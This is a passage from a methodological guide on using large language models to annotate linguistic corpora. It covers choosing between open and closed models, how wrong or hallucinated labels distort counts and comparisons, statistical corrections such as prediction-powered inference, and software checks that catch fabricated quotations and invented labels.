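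Researchers can also cause a similar problem themselves by using gold-standard items as examples in the prompt. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn against this in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, since a model that has just been shown the right label will score too well. The problem applies equally to open-weight models, but researchers can prevent it by keeping the prompt examples separate from the gold-standard items.

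### Should linguists avoid closed models?

Several researchers think open models should be the default. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, argue that psychologists should prioritise open models and standardise how they report their use of language models. Two of these researchers also contributed to Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Michaelov and colleagues are stricter and would allow reviewers to reject a paper that draws conclusions from closed models without dealing with the risks.

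The main argument on the other side is accuracy. A study that anyone can repeat is of little use if its labels are wrong. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2026), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, compared four closed and three open-weight models on nine tasks from management research. The best model of each kind had these kappas with the human labels:

| Task | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
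|---|---|---|
| Type of business proposal | 0.605 | 0.566 |
| Product attributes in reviews | 0.554 | 0.501 |
| Intention of an utterance | 0.427 | 0.251 |
| Breakdowns in dialogue | 0.727 | 0.744 |
| Presence of connectedness | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Type of connectedness | 0.371 | 0.338 |
| Toxic language | 0.471 | 0.389 |
| Criticism of academic papers | 0.570 | 0.580 |
| Sentiment | 0.918 | 0.935 |

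"Connectedness" here means that a product description conveys emotional or social connection. A closed model did best on six tasks, usually by a small margin. The margin was larger for identifying the intention of an utterance, the task closest to labelling speech acts. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones. A linguist should therefore test both open and closed models on their own scheme before accepting the drawbacks of a closed one.

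Open-weight models are not perfectly reproducible either. Fang and colleagues note that small differences in settings, wording or computing environment can change the output of any model. But a linguist can store a copy of an open-weight model, so that the weights stay the same, and share it if the licence allows.

A closed model's annotations can also outlast the model. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for producing solutions that people can verify, such as mathematical proofs. Annotations are similar in some ways, because if a linguist publishes the texts with their labels, others can check without access to the model whether a quoted word occurs and whether its label fits the definition. They can also correct errors and recalculate the results.

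Labels are often a matter of judgement, so readers cannot verify them as conclusively as a proof. Copyright may prevent the linguist from publishing the texts, and nobody is likely to check all 143,933 decisions about *consider*. Publishing the annotated texts also doesn't help anyone annotate new texts in the same way.

### Finding a substitute in advance

Human annotators also leave, but Cheng and colleagues point out that researchers can train new ones with the same guidelines. A retired model has no equivalent successor. They use the term "robust reproducibility" for the ability to reproduce annotation results after the original model is no longer available, and propose a procedure called SILICON to achieve it.

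The procedure first reduces errors from unclear instructions and unreliable human labels, because either could otherwise cause an apparent difference between two models. The researchers had annotators label a sample, discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines and repeat this until they agreed on a new sample at the first attempt. On the six tasks where they did this, GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the revised guidelines than with the original ones. Changing where the guidelines appeared in the prompt had no statistically detectable effect.

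The next step is to look for an open-weight backup while the closed model is still available. Both models label the same items, and a logistic regression compares how often each matches the human label:

log-odds of a match = α₀ + α₁ · (1 for the open-weight model, 0 for the closed one)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of a match. If the closed model matches 80% of the labels and the open-weight model matches 75%, their odds of a match are 4 and 3, and α₁ is ln(3/4) = −0.29. Cheng and colleagues accept the open-weight model as a backup if the 95% confidence interval for α₁ includes zero. Every task on which a closed model did best had at least one such backup.

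This result is weaker than it may seem, because small samples make the test easy to pass. Cheng and colleagues suggest 100 to 200 documents. With 200 items, and assuming that the two models' errors are unrelated, the interval in the example runs from about −0.76 to 0.18. It includes zero, so the open-weight model passes despite making a quarter more errors. With 1,000 items the interval would run from −0.50 to −0.08, and the model would fail. An open-weight model even passed as a backup for annotating the intention of an utterance, where the best open-weight kappa was 0.18 lower, perhaps partly because the test uses plain accuracy, which does not correct for chance. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole interval to stay within it.

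Two models can also be equally accurate and still produce different annotations. If each labels about 80% of sentences correctly in a scheme with two labels, but they make their mistakes on different sentences, they agree on only about 60%. One might miss apologies while the other labels too many sentences as apologies. Before the provider shuts down the closed model, a linguist can have both models annotate part of the corpus and compare their labels, including how often each model uses each category.

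## How do hallucinated annotations change a study's findings?

A few wrong labels can cause a large error in a study's results, especially when a linguist counts something rare or compares kinds of text on which the model makes mistakes at different rates.

### Counting a rare feature

Suppose a linguist has 10,000 sentences from conversations, and 200 of them contain an apology. A model finds 180 of these, a recall of 90%. It also wrongly flags 294 of the other 9,800 sentences, or 3%.

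| | Apology | No apology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model labels about 96.9% of the sentences correctly, but only 180 of the 474 sentences it flags contain an apology, a precision of 38%. Apologies therefore seem to occur in 4.74% of sentences, when the true figure is 2%. The wrongly flagged sentences outnumber the correctly flagged ones because sentences without an apology are 49 times as common as sentences with one. If half the sentences contained an apology, the same model would correctly flag 4,500 and wrongly flag 150, and its precision would be 97%.

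Suppose the linguist also has 10,000 sentences from emails, and 200 of these contain an apology too. The model again finds 180, but wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, perhaps because people report other people's apologies less often in emails. That adds 98 false apologies, so the model flags 278 sentences in total, or 2.78%. The linguist would conclude that people apologise 70% more often in conversation, although the true rates are the same.

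A significance test would not reveal that the difference is false. The difference is more than seven times its standard error, so it would be highly significant on any standard test. Annotating more sentences would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

The same errors can hide a real difference. If 4.2% of the email sentences contained an apology, the model would flag about 4.74% of all the email sentences, the same share as in the conversations.

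Omissions also distort comparisons between texts. ChatGPT listed about as many evaluative items for a short TED talk as for one more than four times as long. That is about 30 items per thousand words for the short talk and 6 for the long one, so the short talk would look five times as evaluative even if it isn't. Invented labels can have a similar effect if software discards them, because the items they marked then go uncounted.

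### Correcting the count with known error rates

A linguist who knows how often the model errs can work back to the true rate. Let *p* be the true share of sentences with an apology, *s* the model's recall, and *f* the share of sentences without an apology that it wrongly flags. The share it flags altogether is

q = s · p + f · (1 − p)

and solving for *p* gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The corrected figure is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.03) = 0.02 for the conversations and (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.02 for the emails. Both are right, and the false difference between the two disappears.

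The correction fails if the linguist wrongly assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere. In a mixed sample of conversations and emails, the model wrongly flags about 2% of sentences. Using *f* = 0.02 for both text types gives corrected rates of 3.1% for conversations and 0.9% for emails, which increases the false difference from 1.96 percentage points to 2.23. The correction always enlarges the difference when it uses the same recall and *f* for both text types, because it then divides the difference by *s* − *f*, which is less than 1. Using the conversations' error rates for the emails is even worse, since it gives a rate below zero.

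The error rates are also estimates. If the linguist checks 200 conversation sentences without an apology and finds that the model flagged six of them, the estimate of *f* is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The corrected rate is 3.8% at the lower end and negative at the upper end. For a rare feature, a small uncertainty about *f* can therefore exceed the rate the linguist wants to measure.

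### Random and systematic error

Errors are random with respect to text type if the model is equally likely to make them in conversations and in emails. They still inflate the total, because 294 false apologies far outnumber 20 missed ones. They can't create a difference between the two text types, but they make a real one look smaller. If the true rates were 2% and 4%, and the model missed 10% of real apologies and wrongly flagged 3% of everything else in both text types, it would report 4.74% and 6.48%. The second rate would then appear to be 37% higher than the first, when it is really twice as high.

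The errors that produce false differences are systematic ones, which favour certain words, categories or text types. A Thai corpus shows how they can go unnoticed even when scores are excellent. Thai is written without spaces between words, and Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues (2026), in *khammoon*, wanted to split 70 million characters of text into the smallest units that carry meaning. They used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, as the annotator.

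In a human-labelled sample, 97.7% of the boundaries the model placed were right, and it found 96.9% of the boundaries it should have. But it tended to leave common compounds whole, such as the words for "community", "law" and "book". It missed 2,859 boundaries inside Thai text, across 505 different strings, and 20 of those strings accounted for 39% of the misses.

That concentration doesn't prove much by itself, since frequent words give a model more chances to make errors. Better evidence comes from a small segmentation program that the researchers trained on the model's labels. If the errors had been random, the program would probably have averaged some of them out. But its recall on a separate set of texts was 94.8%, the same as the model's.

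The effect on a study depends on what the linguist counts. The number of boundaries the model placed is 0.969/0.977 = 99.2% of the true number, because the wrongly added ones nearly make up for the missing ones. An estimate of how many units Thai texts contain would therefore barely change. But a study of the Thai word for "country" would lose many of its examples, especially in texts about Thailand, because the country's Thai name combines the words for "country" and "Thai" and the model often failed to split it.

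The errors also varied by text type, as in the apologies example. The model missed 3.1% of the boundaries in a sample of news, novels, encyclopedia entries and articles, but 5.2% of those in documents about finance, law, medicine and retail.

Rules can often repair systematic errors. Sirichotedumrong and colleagues took short Thai strings that people had always split the same way and applied those splits throughout the corpus. This added 558,217 boundaries and removed 115,946. After a second round of correction and some training on the human labels, their program's recall rose from 94.8% to 99.3%.

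### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this problem. The title refers to a wrong conclusion caused by a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

The researchers collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, including politeness, humour, stance and political ideology. They had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. Sixteen of the models were open-weight, and the other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were closed.

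They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions. A false finding is a significant difference that appears only with the model labels, and a missed finding is one that appears only with the human labels. In a reversed finding, both the human and the model labels show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

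| Labels | False findings | Missed findings | Reversed findings | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% | 32.1% | 5.3% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The rate of false findings covers hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates cover hypotheses where they show one. The overall risk weights the two groups equally, so it is half the sum of the three rates.

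GPT-4o's labels produced a false finding in about a quarter of cases, while labels chosen at random rarely did, partly because many comparisons were borderline. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, changing a few labels was enough to make the result statistically significant, and the rate of false findings was nearly 70%. Systematic error also seems to have contributed, since on several tasks models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than labels with the same F1 score but randomly placed errors.

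High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

A finding can reverse even when the model agrees fairly well with people. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label 2,300 headlines by whether they treated global warming as a serious concern, to test whether headlines that did so used more words like *expert* and *proven*. They used more of these words according to GPT-4o's labels, but fewer according to the human labels. GPT-4o agreed with people better on this task, with a kappa of 0.57, than on the study's other two kinds of annotation.

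Baumann and colleagues calculated their figures by treating the conclusion from the human labels as the truth, although it is also an estimate. Their checks suggest that uncertainty in the human results made little difference. They also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. The models they tested are old, so the study can't show how much better current ones would do.

### Choosing the prompt after seeing the results

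A linguist who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting result can prove almost anything. Baumann and colleagues counted the hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gave a particular wrong answer:

- For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, some combination produced a significant one.
- For 98.1% of those with a real difference, some combination hid it.
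- For 68.3% of those with a real difference, some combination reversed it.

These numbers are less surprising given that each task had at least 90 combinations. If each combination has a one-in-four chance of a false finding, at least one will probably produce it. More worryingly, limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false finding for 69.7% of hypotheses and a missed finding for 68.1%. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell that others were tried.

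A linguist can bias a study's findings without being dishonest. They may find the results odd, conclude that the prompt was unclear and rewrite it, but leave the prompt alone when the results look as expected. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models, prompts and tests in advance, and reporting every combination tried. Choosing a model by its agreement with human labels is safer than choosing it by its results, but it reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

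Better prompts may not help much. In a statistical analysis of what predicts wrong conclusions, prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. This figure understates the prompt's importance, because a good prompt also raises accuracy, which the analysis counted separately. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation, so it is hard to predict which studies will reach wrong conclusions.

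### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of assuming error rates, a linguist can have an expert label a random sample and use it to correct the model's result directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple formula for a mean or a share:

θ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]

- θ is the corrected estimate, for example the share of sentences with an apology.
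- N is the number of sentences that only the model has labelled, and f(x̃ⱼ) is its label for one of them, 1 for an apology and 0 otherwise.
- n is the number of sentences that the expert has labelled too. For each of these, f(xᵢ) is the model's label and yᵢ the expert's.

The first sum is the model's answer. The second is the amount by which the model overshoots on the expert's sample. The 95% confidence interval is

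θ ± 1.96 · √(σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ²(f − y) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²(f) the variance of its labels.

Suppose the expert labels another 500 sentences from conversations and finds ten apologies. The model flags nine of the ten and 15 other sentences, so its rate is 4.8% and the expert's is 2%. Subtracting the 2.8-point difference from the model's 4.74% gives 1.94%, which is close to the true rate, with an interval of ± 1.6 points.

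However, the expert's labels alone give 2% ± 1.2 points, so adding the model's labels made the estimate less precise. According to *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), the correction makes an estimate for a large corpus more precise only if the variance of the model's errors is smaller than the variance of the expert's labels. In the conversations, the variance is 0.031 for the errors and 0.020 for the expert's labels. In the emails, where the model wrongly flags only 1%, the variance of the errors is about 0.012, and the interval shrinks to ± 1.0 point.

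A refined version, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much weight the model's labels receive. A weight of 0 leaves them out, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. For the conversations, the best weight is about 0.36, which gives an interval of ± 1.0 point, narrower than the interval from the expert's labels alone.

For a rare feature, using a model still only modestly reduces the number of expert labels needed. To estimate the share of apologies in conversations to within half a percentage point, a linguist would need about 3,000 expert labels without the model and about 2,200 with it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such samples and warns that researchers who treat model labels as expert labels will underestimate how many texts they need.

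### Design-based supervised learning

Linguists often want to know more than a share, for example how apologies depend on a speaker's age and on the type of text at once. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with a corrected value that can go into an ordinary regression:

Ỹ = g + (R/π) · (Y − g)

Here *Y* is the expert's label, and *g* is a prediction of *Y* based on the model's label and other information about the sentence. *R* is 1 if the expert has labelled the sentence and 0 if not, and π is the probability with which the linguist selected the sentence for the expert to label.

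Suppose the model has wrongly flagged a sentence, and *g* is 0.4 because only about 40% of flagged sentences contain an apology. The linguist sends a random 5% of sentences to the expert. If this one isn't among them, its value stays at 0.4. If it is, the value becomes 0.4 + (1/0.05) · (0 − 0.4) = −7.6. Averaged over both possibilities, the value is 0.95 · 0.4 + 0.05 · (−7.6) = 0, which is the correct label. The average equals the correct label for any *g*, so a poor model makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

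Egami and colleagues simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate, and the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a set of texts that may contain misinformation, an open-weight model was right 77.6% of the time, and its uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true share. When corrected with 100 expert labels, the intervals contained it 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 expert labels alone. On a task where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the typical error with the correction was 4.9 points, barely better than the 5.0 for expert labels alone.

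The linguist can also give some sentences a higher chance of selection than others, as long as every sentence has some chance and the probabilities are known. This helps a great deal with rare features. For example, the expert could label all 474 flagged sentences from the conversations and a random 500 of the 9,526 others. They would confirm 180 apologies and might find one that the model had missed. That one would represent about 19 apologies, so the estimate would be 199, or 2.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8% to 2.9%. Labelling the same number of sentences at random would give an interval of about 1.2% to 3.0%.

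The expert should not see the model's labels while doing this. According to *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators given a model's suggestions tended to adopt them.

### Sending doubtful texts to the expert

Gligorić and colleagues propose confidence-driven inference, which uses the model's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label. As the human labels come in, a small program estimates how confidence relates to error, and the method then favours texts on which the model is probably wrong. It weights the labels to correct for this uneven selection and also adjusts the weight of the model's labels.

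In one test, they estimated how hedges, such as *perhaps*, and first-person plural pronouns affect how polite a request sounds. With GPT-4o's labels alone, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 52% of trials for hedges and 69% for pronouns. Confidence-driven inference with 500 human labels was as precise as using 650 human labels alone for hedges and about 2,100 for pronouns. When the researchers selected texts at random and gave the model's labels full weight, the estimates were less precise than with the 500 human labels alone.

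The method works with a closed model because it needs only a written confidence estimate. Token probabilities could also help where the provider reports them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that keeping the probability of every label, rather than just the most likely label, can make corrected regressions more precise.

### What the corrections assume

All these methods need expert labels for texts that represent the whole corpus. If the expert skips the difficult sentences, the correction will reflect only the model's errors on the easy ones. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, also warn against "double-dipping", using the same labelled data to train a model and to correct its results. This makes the model's errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow. A linguist who rewrites a prompt until it works well on 200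 expert-labelled sentences runs the same risk, and should use different expert-labelled sentences for the correction.

The expert labels also have to be correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this condition for projects in which ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert decides the labels for a random part of it. In the paper's experiments, using the annotators' labels together with the expert's reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's alone.

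Researchers disagree about whether the corrections are worth using. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining human and model labels and found that the corrections reduced false findings. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference lowered the rate of false findings to about the 5% expected by chance, while mixing human and model labels without correction left it above 30%. But the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, and in some cases the share missed rose by 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels worked best, with an overall risk of about 20%.

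This seems to contradict the proofs that a well-tuned correction can't do worse than human labels alone. One possible explanation is that those proofs hold for large samples, and 100 or even 1,000 labels may be too few to estimate the model's errors well. The result is also an average over many tasks and mostly weaker models. Linguists can compare the two confidence intervals on their own data without labeling more of it, because the corrected analysis already requires the human labels. Fang and colleagues point to free software for both main methods, *ppi_py* for Python and *dsl* for R.

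To correct for hallucinated annotations, the linguist also has to draw the expert's sample from the corpus, not from the model's output. If ChatGPT lists 381 evaluative items and an expert checks a random 100 of them, the expert can find fabricated items but not omissions. It is better to sample sentences and compare the model's count of items in each with the expert's. The correction then accounts for both kinds of error in the totals, but fabricated quotations remain in the data, and the linguist may still print one as an example.

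## Which hallucinated annotations can software catch?

Software can easily catch most fabricated quotations by searching the text for them. It can also catch every label that is not in the annotation scheme. It is much worse at catching a label that is in the scheme but is applied to words in the text that do not support it.

### Searching the text for each quotation

The simplest check is to search the source text for every word or sentence the model reports. If ChatGPT lists *astounding* for a TED talk and the word is not in the transcript, the software rejects the item. The same search catches altered text, such as *I forgot your birthday* where the source has *I missed your birthday*. It does not catch omissions or wrong labels.

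A fabricated item can still pass if the same word occurs elsewhere in the text, so the search should cover only the sentence or line being annotated. The annotation tool by Tichý and colleagues requires the model to repeat the word it is labelling, and can prompt it again if the word is wrong. This catches an answer about the wrong piece of text, but not a wrong label.

Repeated words can make an annotation ambiguous. *He said sorry, and I'm sorry too* contains *sorry* twice, but only the second is the speaker's own apology. If the model outputs "*sorry* = APOLOGY", software can't determine which one it labelled. Kasner and colleagues attached each annotation to the first match, which would be wrong here, although such cases were rare in their preliminary tests. Another solution is to have the model number the occurrence it labels. Semin and colleagues tried this on an artificial task with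 many repeated words, and Llama 3.3's F1 score rose from 48.5% to 86.5%. The method made no clear difference on ordinary texts, where spans seldom repeat, and it relies on the model's ability to count.

An exact search also rejects harmless changes. One of Semin and colleagues' texts had spaces around its hyphens, as in *Saint - Gaudens*, and Llama wrote *Saint-Gaudens*. A similarity threshold loose enough to accept this change would also accept some that reverse the meaning. *Saint-Gaudens* differs from the source by two characters out of 15, which makes it 87% similar, but *I am now sorry* differs from *I am not sorry* by only one character out of 14, which makes it 93% similar. It is safer to remove known harmless differences, such as spacing and capital letters, from both texts and then require an exact match.

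Whether a difference is harmless depends on the study. The eighteenth-century letters in Tichý and colleagues' tests contain the spellings *grat* and *destress* for "great" and "distress". A model that modernises these spellings does little damage to a study of emotion words but ruins a study of spelling.

Semin and colleagues also developed a way to prevent misquotation by letting the model generate only tokens that continue a stretch of the input. Every quotation then matches the input, but the model may still quote the wrong stretch. The method raised one model's F1 score for marking grammatical errors from 15.5% to 23.0%, but lowered Llama's score for marking names from 81.7% to 79.8%. It needs access to the raw score of every token, so the researchers could not use it with the closed model GPT-5-mini.

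### Checking labels against a list

Software can catch invented labels by comparing each label with the list in the scheme. This check would have caught "difficulty" and "ease" in the TED study. Software can also repair a misspelling such as *climate-impats* by substituting the nearest real label.

Tichý and colleagues used this check with a very long list, the headwords of an Old English dictionary. The models had to give each word its headword, for example *cuman* ("come") for *com*. If the answer was not in the dictionary under the right word class, the software either standardised its spelling or sent the model up to 30 similar headwords and asked it to try again. It intervened in 3,418 of 36,998 answers:

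| Action | Answers | Corrected | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised the spelling | 563 | 560 | 1 |
| Asked the model again | 2,855 | 2,155 | 219 |

Overall, the check increased accuracy by almost seven percentage points. But as many as 700 of the 2,855 retries ended in a wrong headword, counting the 219 in the table and up to 481 that were wrong both before and after the retry. Every final answer was in the dictionary, so nothing flags these errors any more.

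### Forcing a fixed format

Software can also prevent invented labels while the model is generating its answer. As *Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains, it rules out every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1:

p′(i) = p(i) / α

where α is the total probability of the permitted tokens.

Suppose a model labels *I missed your birthday* and gives the invented label EXCUSE a probability of 70%, REASON 20% and INTENSIFIER 10%, each a single token. Only the last two are in the scheme, so α, the total probability of the allowed labels, is 0.3. A forced format raises REASON to 67% and INTENSIFIER to 33%, so at temperature 1 the model will call the phrase an intensifier a third of the time. Without the forced format, the linguist would usually have seen EXCUSE and known that something was wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Structured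 Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion can be large when α is small.

Labels made of several tokens can also go wrong partway through. If the model starts the invented label PROTEST with the token PRO, and PROMISE is the only permitted label that starts with PRO, the software will force the model to complete it as PROMISE, however improbable that label was.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured the effect of forcing an output format on very small models, in tasks other than annotation. The share of outputs in the right format rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share with the right format and a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Forcing the format therefore produced no additional correct answers in that format. The leading closed models are far more capable, so these percentages are weak evidence about them.

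*Constrained Decoding* is more favourable, arguing that, with the same prompt and reasoning, a forced format generally improves answers because it shifts probability from invalid answers to valid ones. In annotation, accuracy may therefore rise while the remaining errors become harder to find. This is inferred from how the method works, as neither study measured what happens to invented labels in a linguistic scheme. To find out, a linguist can have the model annotate a sample without the forced format and see which labels it invents.

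A forced format can also prevent useful reasoning. Semin and colleagues noticed that when the format left room, some models spontaneously reasoned before answering, which could improve the answer. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and forcing the format only at the end.

### Three hallucinated links in 10,928 records

A model that chooses from a list in the prompt may rarely invent a label. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of British car adverts in which phrases such as *cruise control* are linked to the manufacturer's list of features for that exact car. For most records, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose from up to 100 numbered candidates. Software checked that each link was among the candidates and that each phrase occurred in the advert. It found three hallucinated links in 10,928 records, or 0.03%.

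This low count shows that the model almost always kept to the list. It does not show that the model can quote reliably, because human annotators had already corrected the phrases. It also does not show that the links were right, since a link to the wrong feature on the list passes both checks.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra judged 1,445 links that had passed the checks, and rejected 1.5% and 2.3% of them, respectively. Both models rejected 17 of the same links, including one from "Speed Limiter" to *Cruise Control*. Those 17 are 1.2% of the links judged, about forty times the rate of hallucinated links. The models were told to reject only links they were confident were wrong, and they did not look for missing links.

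On 210 adverts with human annotations, Gemini's precision was 77.3% and its recall was 64.2%. Some of the links counted as errors were probably correct, because the human annotators often left out links that applied.

In an earlier step of the project, older Gemini models did much worse when they had to sort the features in each catalogue into groups, which meant writing out the feature names. They invented entries equal to 7% of the catalogue's size and left out 40% of the real features. The 0.03% rate for choosing from a numbered list therefore can't be applied to a task like the TED study, in which the model has to write out what it finds.

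### Repeating the annotation

ChatGPT listed different numbers of items in two runs on the same TED talks. A linguist can treat items that appear in only one run as doubtful, but an item that appears in every run may still be wrong.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with each model answering the same question 50 times. The correlation between how often a model repeated its most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so consistency barely helped to find the errors. Most annotation tasks are easier than these questions, so fewer of the consistent labels would be wrong.

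Ding also found that some of the consistency came from the order of the answer options. Linguists can partly control for this by listing the labels in a different order in each run. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which had seven models label 3,000 tweets, compares labels between different task designs as well as between runs of the same design. A label that changes when the linguist rearranges the task is doubtful, even if the original prompt always produces it.

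### Asking a second model

A second model works best as a check if its errors are unrelated to the first model's. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of sentences in a scheme with five labels. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, they will choose the same wrong label for 0.25% of sentences, so about 0.3% of the labels they agree on will be wrong.

Real models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If the second model in the example is wrong on 60% of the sentences that the first gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong label in 87% of those cases, then 5.7% of the labels they agree on will be wrong, about twenty times as many as if their errors were independent.

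More models don't necessarily help. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but the vote often failed to select the right answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that almost all pairs of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, and that the overlap was greater for more accurate models. According to *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), statistical methods that estimate the right label from several annotators assume that annotators err independently, and correlated errors can make these methods favour the wrong label.

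A second model still helps find doubtful items, because when two models give an item different labels in a scheme with one right answer, at least one label is wrong.

### Stated confidence

Some closed models don't return token probabilities, so a linguist may have to rely on the confidence level written in the model's answer. To test its accuracy, researchers group the annotations by confidence level and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct labels. The average gap between the two is called the expected calibration error.

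*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured the error in the stated confidence of 19 language models. The error was only about seven percentage points for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, and more than twice as large for the other 16 models. DeepSeek V3.2 gave no confidence estimate for 55% of the items.

Even accurate confidence scores may not help a linguist find the errors. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every label 90% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but the linguist still doesn't know which labels to check. On 50 science questions, Ding found that correctness had a correlation of 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.31 with agreement between runs, but the sample was too small to show which predicts correctness better.

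### Reconstructing a text from its label

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) proposes a test for labels when no reliable gold standard exists. If a label describes a passage accurately, a model given only the label and a rough description of the passage's topic, length and style should be able to write something similar.

Suppose the model has labelled a passage from a bank's annual report as negative. It then writes 100 negative passages of the same kind. Another program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the average similarity between the original *y* and the *N* new passages ŷᵢ:

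τ = (1/N) Σ cos(y, ŷᵢ)

To find out how high τ should be, Hansen has the model write passages from the label, then repeats the calculation with these passages in place of the original. The test rejects the label if τ is lower than 95% of these results.

The result counts only if two further conditions hold. When labeling its own new passages, the model must assign the label it wrote each passage from in at least 90% of cases, and passages written from different labels must be clearly distinguishable.

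Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five passages. All five labels passed when the choices were positive, neutral and negative. With five grades of sentiment, the model labelled two passages "mostly negative", but it gave that label to its own "mostly negative" passages only 7% and 5% of the time. The test also correctly rejected the model's annotation that the bank's report discussed investments, but it rejected some sensible labels too.

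The differences in similarity are small. For the bank's report, τ was 0.623 and the threshold 0.620, while negative and positive passages had an average similarity of 0.577. Most of the similarity evidently comes from topic and style. A single word's label, such as singular or plural for a noun, would affect a passage's meaning even less, so the test is unlikely to work for many linguistic annotations.

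Hansen acknowledges that the test misses errors that cancel out. For example, a model might label positive texts as negative and also write positive texts when asked for negative ones, and vice versa. Hansen considers this highly unlikely, but it seems more likely for technical categories, because one misunderstanding can cause both errors. If a model takes *Appreciation* to mean gratitude, it will label thanks as *Appreciation* and also write thanks when asked for *Appreciation*, so the wrong label could pass the test.

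On sentences from financial news, the test accepted about half of the cases in which Claude chose "positive" and people had chosen "neutral". Hansen suggests that Claude noticed likely effects on share prices that people had missed. The test may also have accepted wrong labels, but this cannot be checked without a gold standard.

### Which check catches which error?

Software mainly misses unsupported labels on real text, because they pass both the text search and the label check. *Beyond Hard Labels* cites research in which models departed from the researchers' definitions even though their labels looked plausible. If a model does this consistently, repeated runs won't reveal it, and a second model may make the same mistake.

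| Check | Fabricated item | Altered text | Invented label | Unsupported label | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the text | Yes, unless the words occur elsewhere | Yes, if the match must be exact | No | No | No |
| List of labels | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Forced format | No | No | Prevents it | No, and may add some | No |
| Repeated runs | If it varies | If it varies | If it varies | If it varies | If it varies |
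| Second model | If not shared | If not shared | If not shared | If not shared | If not shared |
| Stated confidence | If confidence is low | If confidence is low | If confidence is low | If confidence is low | No |
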